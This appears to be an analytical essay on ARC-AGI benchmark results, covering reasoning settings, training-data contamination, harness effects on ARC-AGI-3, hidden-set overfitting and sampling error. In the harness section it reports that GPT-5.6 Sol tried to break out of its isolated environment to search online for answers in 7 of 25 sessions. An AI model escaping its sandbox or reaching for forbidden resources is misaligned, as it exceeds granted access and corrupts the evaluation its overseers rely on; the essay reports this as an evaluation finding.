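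In April 2025, more reasoning made almost no difference on ARC-AGI-2, because o3 and o4-mini could hardly solve any of it. For DeepSeek's model, raising reasoning from low to max added 15.4 points on ARC-AGI-2 but only 5 points on ARC-AGI-1, from 84.0% to 89.0%. On both benchmarks, the change removed about 30% of the failures.

Poetiq's harness removed 33% of Gemini 3 Pro's failures. These are different models, so the match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that a reasoning setting can change a score about as much as a good harness. The result of comparing a harness with "the model alone" can therefore depend heavily on the reasoning setting used for the latter.

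ARC Prize also shows which public tasks DeepSeek's model solved at each thinking setting. Among the first 30 tasks in its list, low solved 11, and high and max solved 18 each. High and max each solved three tasks that the other failed, so together they solved 21. Two runs at the same setting might differ just as much, but anyone who pooled high and max could still expect to solve more tasks than with either alone, as with two separate solvers.

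### ARC tasks in the training data

OpenAI's statement about the o3 preview is the most direct evidence that a commercial model was trained on ARC tasks. For Gemini 3, the evidence is that Chollet and colleagues noticed Deep Think using ARC's colours for the digits 3 and 6 in its reasoning.

The digit 3 is green only by convention among people who display ARC tasks. A model that knew the ten colours but guessed which digit each one stood for would match two digits correctly only one time in 90. Deep Think had evidently seen ARC material in training and recognised the format from the digits alone.

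That doesn't show how much ARC material Google used, or whether it used any on purpose. The colour code also appears in papers and public software about ARC, so a model could learn it without practising on the tasks. Knowing that 3 is green doesn't help a model find a rule, but knowing that a puzzle comes from ARC may, because the model can then try the kinds of rule that ARC tasks usually have.

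ARC Prize calls the broader problem "overfitting on knowledge". In ordinary overfitting, a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones, so testing on hidden tasks reveals it. But a reasoning model can adapt what it learned in training to somewhat different problems. If the public and hidden tasks are very similar in kind, a model trained on enough public material can do well on hidden tasks it has never seen. Its score would then overstate how well it handles unfamiliar kinds of problem.

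ARC Prize believes this is happening on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. It can't tell whether the companies are doing it deliberately or how many points it is worth.

### Whether the hidden tasks are still new

One objection is that every hidden task has its own rule, which no amount of public material reveals. Chollet and colleagues describe this as the defining characteristic of the benchmark in the same report where they warn about knowledge overfitting.

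The two claims are compatible if the new rules are made of familiar parts. A hidden task might require the solver to slide an object until it touches another and then recolour it according to its number of holes. A model that has practised both steps on hundreds of puzzles still has to work out that this task combines them, but that is much easier than coming up with both ideas from the demonstrations.

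DeepSeek's scores partly support the reply. The model scored 46.0% at its low setting and 61.4% at max, presumably with the same weights and therefore the same knowledge of ARC. The extra 15 points had to come from work on the hidden tasks during the test. The scores don't show what the first 46 points depended on.

The early results on ARC-AGI-2 also count against a simple version of the overfitting argument. The new benchmark kept the old format, and the released o3 was probably trained on ARC-AGI-1 tasks. It still scored under 3% on ARC-AGI-2, so familiarity with the format and the older tasks was not enough for a high score.

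Scores then rose above 90% in about a year and a half, while the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks were available to anyone training a model. The models also improved at almost everything else in that time, so we can't tell from the rise alone whether they reason better or were better prepared. A tester could give a model the same hidden tasks in a form it wouldn't recognise, such as with unfamiliar symbols in place of digits. But a small drop in score would prove little, because Land found that a poor way of writing down the grids can itself lower performance by around 10%.

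ARC-AGI-3 provides a rougher test because it replaces the demonstrations with interactive games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that kept its reasoning between requests. A model that was only good at familiar grid puzzles should not have reached either score. Developers can do some preparation for ARC-AGI-3 too, using its public environments, but these scores make it unlikely that knowledge of the old format explains most of the recent progress.

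Knowledge overfitting is probably real, but a model still has to find many rules it hasn't been given to score above 90% on hidden tasks. The commercial models resemble NVARC's small model, which also had to find each hidden rule after training on puzzles of the same kind. The size of NVARC's puzzle collection is public, but nobody outside Google knows how much ARC-like material Gemini 3 was trained on.

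## The same model under different harnesses on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize tests models on the grid benchmarks without a harness, but it needs one for ARC-AGI-3. Each game takes many moves, so some software has to send each new screen to the model and keep a record of the earlier ones. ARC Prize now has two versions of this software, and at one reasoning setting the same model scored almost 60 points higher with one than with the other.

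### The games and the scoring rule

Each game takes place on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press four direction keys and two keys whose effect depends on the game, click on a cell, or restart. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, which object they control, or what counts as winning. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones. *Schema* (2026) counts 25 public games with 183 levels in total, 55 semi-private games for ARC Prize's own tests, and 55 private games for the Kaggle contest.

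The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number a person needed on first seeing the game. Only moves in the game count, so reasoning and running code are free. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, gives the current formula. If the human baseline for level *i* is *h<sub>i</sub>* actions and the system finishes it in *a<sub>i</sub>*, the level earns

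*S<sub>i</sub>* = min(1.15, (*h<sub>i</sub>* / *a<sub>i</sub>*)²)

An unfinished level earns nothing. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. If the system finishes the first *k* of *n* levels,

game score = min(1 + 2 + … + *k*, Σ *i* × *S<sub>i</sub>*) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*)

A fast level can make up for a slow one, but no system can score more than the weighted share of levels it finished. For a game with five levels, the formula gives these results:

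| Play | Score |
|---|---|
| Finishes three levels at the human baseline, then gets stuck | 40% |
| Finishes all five with twice as many actions | 25% |
| Finishes all five with ten times as many actions | 1% |

A system can therefore win every game and still get a very low score.

The rule was stricter in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline was then the second-best of ten first-time players, and no level could score more than 1. The baseline is now an upper-median player, which is still demanding. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, which is about what a player gets by finishing every level with 44% more actions than the baseline.

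### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read. It also compacts long conversations by replacing older material with a shorter version, so the model can build on its earlier work.

A model might discover that a switch opens a door and tentatively infer that a shrinking bar shows how many moves are left. If it writes down only the first idea, the Standard harness loses the second, and the model may have to work it out again. The Provider Adapter keeps both ideas available.

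ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses on the semi-private games in September 2026:

| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

People usually compare 62.7% with 99.9%, the best scores in the two columns, but these come from different reasoning settings. The gap is 45 points at the high setting and almost 60 at medium.

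More reasoning helped a lot with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even with reasoning set to "none". That setting should leave little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain probably came from keeping a better record of the conversation itself.

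The 99.9% run with the Provider Adapter also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 for the 62.7% run. On 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter and finished about 3.7 times as fast.

ARC Prize observed that Astra turned the games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. Wind had to write a language for grid puzzles by hand, whereas Astra made up a small one as it played. This shorthand is much more useful if the model still has it on the next move, which may be one reason the harness mattered so much.

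### How the ranking changes

The order of the leading models depends on the harness:

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

Both GPT-6 Astra scores come from ARC Prize's report. The other three Standard scores come from Faisal's news report on the contest results. ARC Prize confirms the other scores in the Provider Adapter column, but its results table gives one score per model and doesn't name the harness. For the two OpenAI models and Gemini, the listed score matches the Provider Adapter figure in other reports, so Fable's 97.7% is almost certainly a Provider Adapter score too.

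Fable leads by 11 points with the Standard harness but falls to third with the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter ranking is much less informative because all four models score close to the maximum. One game out of 55 is worth 1.8 points, so Fable trails GPT-6.2 Astra by little more than one game. The Standard scores separate the models better, though some of the difference may come from how well each model takes notes.

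Comparing scores across the two columns exaggerates progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", and Constantin notes that many people compared this with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, still about eight times as high.

Even with ARC Prize's common harness, progress was very fast. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the top score in March, at 0.37%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* then reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. But the common harness changed during this time. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* mentions a new default prompt that explicitly invites the model to carry information forward. This and the change in the scoring rule make the earliest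 scores hard to compare precisely with the later ones, but neither could plausibly explain a rise from under 1% to 81%.

### OpenAI's two settings

The Provider Adapter resembles a change that OpenAI had proposed in July. Sol's 7.8% had puzzled the company because the model could finish the video game *Pokémon FireRed* from screen images alone. When OpenAI examined Sol's attempts, it found two problems with the official harness:

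1. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them.
2. When the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest messages. A full screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the model could see at most about 42 screens.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it already used in its own products. "Retained reasoning" keeps the model's private reasoning, and "compaction" summarises old messages instead of deleting them. With both on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about one-sixth as many output tokens. Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

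The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. But Sol's score is from the public games, and Opus 5's is from the semi-private games, which seem to be harder. With the official harness, Sol scored 1.7 times as high on the public games as on the semi-private ones. If the same ratio held with the two settings on, Sol would have scored about 22% on the semi-private games, below Opus 5. One model's ratio is weak evidence, but the published scores don't show that Sol was ahead.

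### Agents with code and files on the public games

Outside developers have gone much further than preserving a model's memory. Their systems usually let the model write programs, save files and search a log of everything that has happened. Sol's results on the 25 public games show how large the effect can be:

| Harness | Sol's score |
|---|---|
| Official | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
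| Berman's coding environment | 73.7% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

Jeremy Berman, whose program-search systems had led the earlier benchmarks, built a deliberately simple environment. 凤凰网's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), a Chinese news report, says it consists of a standard coding agent, a command for making moves and a log file, with no code specific to ARC. Opus 5 scored 96.2% in this environment, for a total of $540.

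Opus 5 chose which tools to build. It wrote 269 programs totaling nearly 12,700 lines of code, including programs to read the screen in all 25 games, search functions for 23 and working simulators for nine. A simulator is especially useful under this scoring rule because the model can try many moves in it without taking any actions in the real game.

Sol scored 22.5 points less than Opus 5 in the same environment and took about three times as many actions, so the model still matters a great deal even with a good harness. Sol also tried to break out of its isolated environment and look for answers online in 7 of its 25 sessions, while Opus 5 never did. Berman had disabled internet access, but an agent that gets online might find solutions to public games.

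The Schema harness, described by Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, requires the model to write the rules of each game as a program, which Berman left optional. The model tests that program against the moves recorded so far and uses it to plan. This is program search again, with the game's history in place of the demonstrations. The reported score of 95.35% is slightly inflated because the researchers took every game that scored below 80, reran it at a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result.

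### AVO's two figures

NVIDIA reports a larger gain from AVO, its system for long-running agents, which it says raised Claude Opus 5's score "from a 30% model baseline to 100%". NVIDIA presents this as evidence that system design matters as well as the model.

The two figures come from different games. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the baseline as 30.16%, a verified score at the high reasoning setting, and lists the public games separately. Banwait places AVO's 100% among the self-reported results on public games. The 70-point difference therefore reflects both AVO and the easier games. If Opus 5, like Sol, scored 1.7 times as high on the public games, its baseline there would be about 52% and AVO's gain about 48 points. This is a rough estimate, but the gain is still very large. The same problem affects the comparison of Opus 5's 30.2% with its 96.2% in Berman's environment.

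AVO's score is also weak evidence of what its particular design adds, because simpler systems do almost as well on the public games. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports 99.95% with Opus 5 and basic tools for running commands and searching files. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists three other systems between 99.0% and 100%. When several harnesses score this close to the maximum, the public games can't show which is best.

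### What the Duke result shows

Duke University's harness is the usual example of one that doesn't transfer. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with it on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The Decoder concludes that custom strategies don't carry over to new games, and that the screen format can't be holding models back.

The first conclusion is plausible, but two games are too few to establish it, since the unfamiliar game may have been harder. The community leaderboard lists an agent by Alexis Fox and three colleagues that is probably the same harness or a closely related one. It searches the game logs with Python and scored 50.2% across all 25 public games, so it was useful for more than one game. Fox and colleagues later won first place in the 2026 paper awards for giving a model its complete history and letting it search that history with code.

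The second conclusion is weaker. The harness may have helped Opus 4.6 make sense of the grid, in which case its success says little about how well the model reads the grid alone. Banwait tested this with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first level of one public game, which takes a person about 10 actions:

| What the model received | Actions |
|---|---|
| The grid as numbers | 200–300, without finishing |
| A picture | 12–24 |
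| A picture and a description of its parts | 12 |
| The same, with the ability to run code | 6 |

He ran each version only once, so the exact figures don't mean much, but the difference between failing after 200 actions and finishing in 24 is hard to dismiss. Newer models seem to have less trouble reading the grid as numbers. Strands Agents says Opus 5 finished every public level without any images, although it could write programs to analyse the grid.

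### The offline contest

The Kaggle contest tests complete systems on hidden games. Each entry has nine hours on one NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 graphics processor, with no internet access. The small model that won the first mid-contest prize in June scored 1.21. Tufa Labs won the contest with 72.56%, according to Faisal, and nobody had claimed the $700,000 Grand Prize by the end.

Frieder scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard. His agents test ideas about a game with short batches of actions. They save confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files, which remain available when the conversation becomes too long for the model to read at once. He doesn't update the model's weights on the test games, so the agents learn during a game only through the conversation and the files. The files serve many of the functions that the Provider Adapter serves for a commercial model.

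Banwait used the same base model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, on the same hardware and scored 16.53, 59 points below Frieder. The gap reflects more than the harness, because Frieder also compressed the model and trained it on records of earlier sessions. Still, it shows that the name of the base model is a poor guide to an entry's score.

Banwait started from an open harness called Prime Agent, which had scored 95.5 on the public games with Opus 5. His adaptation for an open model scored between 0.00 and 0.27 on the hidden games. The agent restarted levels more than 350 times across ten games and never reached a goal. Overfitting of the harness to the public games could explain the drop, but so could the change of model or time limit. Banwait blames the open model's inability to understand the screen, and his later gains support this explanation.

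### The case for a minimal harness

ARC Prize wants the score to reflect the model's intelligence, not the human intelligence that went into a system built around it. Chollet argues that a truly general system should handle a new game without special instructions, because ordinary people can. Using the same simple harness for every model also makes comparisons easier and exposes weaknesses that a more elaborate harness could hide.

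Anyone who has studied the public games can build knowledge of them into a harness, even without meaning to, which can greatly raise its score on them. In April, ARC Prize listed a "Human Intelligence Harness", with as much human intelligence built into it as possible, that scored 95.3% on the public games. At the time, no model had reached 1% on the hidden games with the official harness. Agno, a company that makes agent software, reported that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.33 on the public games by itself and 96.42 with notes that GPT-5.6 had written about them.

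But a minimal harness can favor some models over others. A model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning does worse when the harness discards it, and another model may lose less. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on hidden games, with settings that contain no knowledge of them, so it can work out the rules. The 37 points missing from its Standard score reflect how well it works with only its own notes. That ability is legitimate to measure, but it is narrower than general intelligence.

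### The case for testing a model as people use it

OpenAI argues that a benchmark always measures a model together with its settings, so testers should use the settings that customers use. It trains its models to keep their private reasoning and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results with Astra support OpenAI's main point.

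Chollet largely accepted this. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to every API user. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but considered it acceptable if testers report the settings and cost. One complaint was that ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered. If so, Sol's 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.2% weren't an equal comparison even before OpenAI changed anything.

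It is hard to say how much "as people use it" should include. Codex users also let the model run code and save files, and Sol scored 73.7% in a similar environment, nearly twice its score with OpenAI's two settings. OpenAI's argument seems to justify those tools as well, but with each added tool the result reflects the product more and the model less. Reporting both a Standard score and a Provider Adapter score is more informative than choosing one, as long as nobody compares one model's higher score with another's lower one.

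### Letting hidden games decide

Another option is to allow any harness but test it only on hidden games. A harness that depends on knowledge of particular public games should then fail, and nobody would have to decide in advance which designs are fair.

Testing on hidden games works well against memorised solutions, because Agno's notes on the public games would be nearly useless on a game with different rules. It can also show that a harness helps with more than familiar games, as Astra's near-perfect score on hidden games does for the Provider Adapter. There is no such evidence for the community systems that score 99% or 100%, because ARC Prize neither verifies those scores nor runs the systems on hidden games.

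Hidden games are less effective against knowledge of what ARC-AGI-3 games have in common. Banwait's system describes the shapes on the screen and guesses which of eight roles each object plays, such as the player's character, the goal or a gauge. On 23 official games he had set aside while building it, the descriptions of shapes and positions were always correct. The guesses about roles were right between 6% and 50% of the time, so the system prompts the model to test each one with an action. Chollet's rule excludes such knowledge of the benchmark's format, but much of it remains useful on a game that nobody has seen.

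A low score on the hidden games doesn't prove overfitting either. Banwait's system finished 143 of the 183 public levels in 8.2 hours, or about 20 minutes per game. A nine-hour contest run covering 55 hidden games would allow less than ten minutes for each. Some of the drop from 59.4% on the public games to 16.53 on the hidden ones may therefore be due to having less time per game, and some to differences in how he calculated the two scores.

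## Hidden sets, repeated submissions and chance

The grid benchmarks also have both public and hidden tasks, and the same system can score very differently on the two. Even on a single hidden set, a score depends partly on luck and on how many times the team submitted.

### One system on two sets of tasks

In 2024, ARC Prize opened a leaderboard for systems that use the internet, and ran them on the 400 public evaluation tasks and the 100 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. The table combines ARC Prize's first results with those in Chollet and colleagues' report on the 2024 contest. The last column gives the standard error, which is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce.

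| System | Public | Semi-private | Drop in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind's solver, 2020 | 39% | 17% | 22 | 4.5 |
| Akyürek and colleagues | 62.8% | 47.5% | 15.3 | 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 14% | 7 | 4.0 |
| Berman, 2024 | 58.5% | 53.6% | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% | 4 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| o1-preview | 21% | 18% | 3 | 4.3 |
| Greenblatt | 42% | 43% | −1 | 5.5 |

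ARC Prize suggested four possible reasons for such gaps: the small number of tasks, public answers in the models' training data, solutions tuned to the public tasks, and unequal difficulty.

Wind's 22-point drop is nearly five standard errors, so chance doesn't explain it. Leaked answers don't either, because his solver contains no trained model. The drop could come from tuning, since Wind could study the public tasks while he chose his grid operations, from harder hidden tasks, or from both. Claude lost a third of its score even though nobody tuned it for ARC. If harder tasks caused all of that loss and would have lowered Wind's score by the same share, his solver would have fallen from 39% to 26%, and tuning would account for the other nine points. This split is very rough, because Claude's drop is small enough to be chance.

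Greenblatt's result is some evidence against a large effect from leaked answers. His system used GPT-4o, which could have been trained on public solutions from GitHub, but it did no better on the public tasks than on the hidden ones. However, the standard error is 5.5 points, so the result is compatible with a true drop of almost ten points from public to hidden tasks.

Seven of the eight systems did worse on the hidden tasks, so the public set was probably somewhat easier. Chollet and colleagues also had anecdotal evidence that the sets differed in difficulty for people.

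The 2024 report calls a score overfit if the public and semi-private results differ by more than ten points. By this rule, both Wind's solver and Akyürek and colleagues' system were overfit. The rule is crude. A system that scores around 50% and is equally good on both sets would be called overfit about 7% of the time by chance, while GPT-4o could never be called overfit for doing worse on the semi-private tasks, because it scored only 9% on the public ones.

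### Leaderboard and final scores in 2025

For ARC-AGI-2, each Kaggle run produces a semi-private score for the leaderboard and a private score for the final ranking. Chollet and colleagues list leaderboard scores for several 2025 teams, and their technical report gives the final scores. Nguyen and Trinh report NVARC's leaderboard score.

| Team | Semi-private | Private | Same submission? |
|---|---|---|---|
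| NVARC | 27.64% | 24.03% | Not confirmed |
| The ARChitects | 16.94% | 16.53% | No |
| MindsAI | 15.42% | 12.64% | Not confirmed |
| Barbadillo | 11.94% | 6.53% | Not confirmed |

The ARChitects switched to their diffusion model between these two scores, so the scores can't be used to compare one system's performance on the two sets. Chollet and colleagues give two scores for MindsAI, 12.6% in the list of winners and 15.42% in the description of the system, but don't say whether both come from the same submission.

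If they do, the drop is 2.78 points, or three and a third tasks. The standard error for a difference between two sets of 120 tasks at this level is about 4.5 points, so chance is enough to explain MindsAI's drop. NVARC's 3.6-point drop is also within one standard error, and Barbadillo's 5.4-point drop is about one and a half standard errors.

The score falls in all three unconfirmed pairs. The teams may have tuned their systems to the leaderboard, or the private tasks may happen to be slightly harder for this kind of solver, which could lower all three scores because the teams faced the same two sets. Chollet and colleagues' rule that at least two people must have solved each task makes the sets more alike for people but doesn't guarantee that they are equally hard for machines.

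Mixing up the two sets can also change who appears to have won. Giotto.ai was first on the listed leaderboard with 27.08% but isn't among the five prize-winners, and Chollet and colleagues don't explain why. NVARC isn't on that leaderboard, presumably because the list predates its best submission. NVIDIA announced NVARC's 24.03% as a "public leaderboard" score, although it is the private leaderboard score.

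### How a leaderboard becomes a training signal

A team never sees the hidden tasks, but it gets a score for each submission. It can change its solver, submit it again and keep the change if the score goes up. This is a slow, manual form of training on the hidden tasks. Some of the changes it keeps will also help the solver on other tasks, and others will only help on those 120.

A team could also probe the hidden set deliberately. For example, it could submit a program that answers only the tasks with very large grids. From the score, the team could work out how many of those tasks it solves and where its solver is weak. But a team can also overfit without intending to, by trying many versions and keeping the best.

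ARC-AGI-1 was especially exposed to this because it used the same 100 private tasks for both the running leaderboard and the final ranking. In the 2024 report, Chollet and colleagues acknowledged that all four contests up to then had used these tasks and returned "on the order of 10,000" scores. They wrote that each score could reveal a tiny amount of information about the hidden tasks, and that this created a significant risk of overfitting. The number of scores may be higher, because they also counted 17,789 entries in 2024 alone, though some may have failed without returning a score.

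There is little sign that this reuse inflated the winning 2024 score. The ARChitects scored 53.5% on the heavily used private set and 56.0% on the semi-private set. If they had fitted their system closely to the private tasks, they should have done worse on the semi-private set. But this evidence is weak because, with 100 tasks in each set, the standard error of the difference is about seven points.

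Chollet and colleagues' remedy was to use larger, separate sets for the leaderboard and the final score. Suppose a team tries 50 changes that have no effect and submits the version with the best leaderboard score. That score will be higher than the solver's real level because the team selected it for being high. The same version's final score will usually be close to the real level, since good luck on one set of tasks doesn't carry over to the other.

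They wrote that this approach "eliminates the risk of overfitting to the private evaluation set". That is nearly true for a single team, but the team with the highest private score still wins, and in a close contest that team has probably had some good luck. In 2025, fourth and fifth place were only one-sixth of a task apart.

The problem of repeated submissions has grown with the contest. In their 2025 report, Chollet and colleagues count 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams, about ten per team. Faisal reports 98,208 entries from 8,466 teams across the two Kaggle contests of 2026. All 189 of Nguyen and Trinh's runs were on the same semi-private set.

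Researchers' own held-out test sets also become less reliable with repeated use. Nguyen and Trinh kept 30 public tasks out of most of their training data to test their reasoning models. They used these tasks so often during development that they no longer consider them an untouched test set.

Self-reported scores have no such second set. ARC Prize says all community results outside the two semi-private grid sets come from public tasks, where a developer can rerun a system any number of times before reporting a score.

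### Luck in the choice of tasks

A hidden set is a sample of the tasks that the test designers could have written. If a solver would solve a fraction *p* of all such tasks, the standard error of its score on *N* of them is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*)

For *N* = 120, this gives:

| Long-run success rate | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 points |
| 25% | 4.0 |
| 50% | 4.6 |
| 85% | 3.3 |
| 90% | 2.7 |

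About two-thirds of scores fall within one standard error of the long-run rate, and about 95% within two. A solver with a long-run rate of 50% could easily score from 41% to 59%. The formula treats each task as either right or wrong, but partial credit for tasks with several test inputs reduces the error slightly.

Very small tests are almost useless for ranking systems. Nguyen and Trinh ran each configuration on four tasks before using it on the hidden set. For a system that solves 30% of tasks, a four-task score has a standard error of 23 percentage points. Over 49 runs, the correlation between the four-task and hidden-set scores was only 0.14.

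### Luck in the run

A solver can also get different scores on the same tasks, because it samples its answers at random and may finish more attempts in one run than in another. Nguyen and Trinh submitted the same configuration of NVARC's 4-billion-parameter model five times and got 33.47%, 34.44%, 27.78%, 32.36% and 32.22%, a difference of eight tasks between the best and worst runs.

Across nine such configurations and 27 runs, the standard deviation was 1.94 points. The solver would vary about this much if it had an even chance of solving each of 22 tasks and always solved or always failed the other 98. At this score level, the formula gives a standard error of about 4.2 points, which already includes the variation between runs. That variation makes up only about a fifth of the variance, and the rest comes from which tasks are in the set. Rerunning a solver on the same tasks can therefore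 remove only a small part of the uncertainty about how it would do on new ones.

When a team runs two configurations once each on the same tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 1.94 × √2, or 2.7 points. Nguyen and Trinh therefore treat differences below about 5.4 points as unresolved. By this standard, Case and Danger's 3.9-point gain from adding AlexNot to NVARC is unresolved.

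The estimate of 1.94 comes from one kind of solver, and its 95% interval runs from 1.46 to 2.87. Nguyen and Trinh have only two repeated pairs for their larger models, too few to show whether those models vary less. One configuration scored 26.81% both times, and the other scored 54.44% and 55.28%.

### Picking the best run

Suppose that a team runs the same solver several times and reports the highest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.94, the best run will on average exceed the solver's mean by this much:

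| Runs | Expected excess of the best run |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 4.9 |

Ten runs, about the average number of entries per team in 2025, are enough to gain three points by chance. This gain grows slowly with more runs, so luck can't explain a very large gain even after hundreds of them. Frieder's 30-point lead over Nguyen and Trinh must therefore come from the systems themselves.

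Nguyen and Trinh's best run with NVARC's model scored 34.86%, but the five runs of that configuration averaged 33.06%, which is the better estimate of its performance. Their best run overall scored 56.67%, using a slightly different token budget from two earlier runs that scored 54.44% and 55.28%. The three runs averaged 55.5%.

Frieder's 87.22% is also the best of his submissions, and he doesn't state in his abstract how many he made. Run-to-run variation is probably smaller at a score this high, because fewer tasks are in doubt. If it again made up a fifth of the variance, the standard deviation would be about 1.4 points, and the best of ten equal runs would be expected to score about two points above their average. This affects comparisons with commercial models, whose scores ARC Prize bases on a single run. Gemini 3.8 Flash's two-point lead over Frieder could therefore understate the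 real difference, though two points is too little to rank them.

### How far 91.25% is from 85%

Chen's system solved 109.5 of the 120 private tasks, or 91.25%, and the 85% target required 102. The score needs no error bar as a contest result, but it is an uncertain estimate of how the system would do on new tasks of the same kind.

A solver with a true rate of 85% would score 91.25% or higher about 3% of the time, so Chen's system probably has a true rate above 85%. But Chen's is the highest score in a large contest. If ten teams had solvers with a true rate of 85% and their luck was independent, the chance that at least one would reach 91.25% would be about one in four. Chen's repeated submissions added little luck to the private score, because Kaggle showed only the semi-private score during the contest.

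It is harder to say whether Chen's system is better than a rival system that only just reached the target. Suppose Chen's system solved 110 tasks and the rival solved 102. Treated as two separate samples, the scores differ by 6.7 percentage points with a standard error of 4.1, so the difference could be due to chance.

A paired comparison is usually sharper because both systems faced the same tasks. An unusually easy set would help both, and a task that both solve or both fail can't show which is better. Only the tasks on which they disagree matter. If the systems are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss, so one can calculate how often chance would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one. All of these splits give Chen a lead of eight tasks:

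| Only Chen's system solves | Only the rival solves | Chance of so uneven a split |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 2 | 4% |
| 12 | 4 | 8% |
| 18 | 10 | 18% |

In the first case, the rival solves no task that Chen's system fails, and the evidence for a real difference is strong. In the last case, the two systems fail entirely different tasks, and pairing doesn't help. Good solvers often fail the same hard tasks, so the real overlap is probably closer to the first case than the last, but the published scores don't show how close.

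Two of Nguyen and Trinh's comparisons on public inputs show how much the pairing can matter. Preferring checked programs to direct answers raised the number of solved inputs from 41 to 50. If those totals came from separate samples, they could easily differ by chance, but gaining nine inputs and losing none would happen by chance only about 0.4% of the time. The retrained model led by six inputs because it solved 29 that the other model missed and missed 23 that the other solved, a split that would be ordinary for two equal models. Some of these inputs belong to the same task and aren't fully independent, so the 0.4% figure is a little too low.

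Outsiders can't do this for the private set without knowing which tasks each team solved. ARC Prize could publish a table of right and wrong answers under anonymous task numbers, without revealing any grids. During a contest, such a table would give teams far more to tune on than one overall score, but that concern matters less now that ARC-AGI-2 has had its last year on Kaggle.

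## Cost and the rules for comparing systems

Most solvers score higher if they get more tries, so it is hard to judge a score without knowing what it cost to produce. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) reran three elaborate systems with high scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and compared them with much simpler methods. One of these methods, called "warming", generated up to five programs with a model, with more randomness each time, and stopped when one passed the problem's example tests. Warming was about as accurate as the best of the elaborate systems. Two of the elaborate systems cost over 50% more than warming, and the third cost over 50 times as much.

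Many researchers had credited such systems' scores to planning, reflection and debugging. Kapoor and colleagues replied that nobody could know this without also testing plain retries, and that evaluations should therefore control for cost. They accepted that elaborate methods might still help on harder problems. ARC's tasks may be hard enough for that, but evaluations on ARC need the same controls, because a solver can retry until a program passes ARC's demonstrations, just as it can with HumanEval's example tests.

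### What cost per task includes

For a commercial model, cost per task is the number of tokens multiplied by the provider's price, divided by the number of tasks. For a model on rented processors, it is the running time per task multiplied by the rental rate. For example, the 150-million-parameter model in *BDH-CQ* (2026) scores 29.5% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, using 0.85 seconds of an NVIDIA H200 processor per task. At $3 an hour, that is $0.0007 per task, or 28 cents for all 400. This excludes the cost of training the model on several large collections of ARC-like puzzles.

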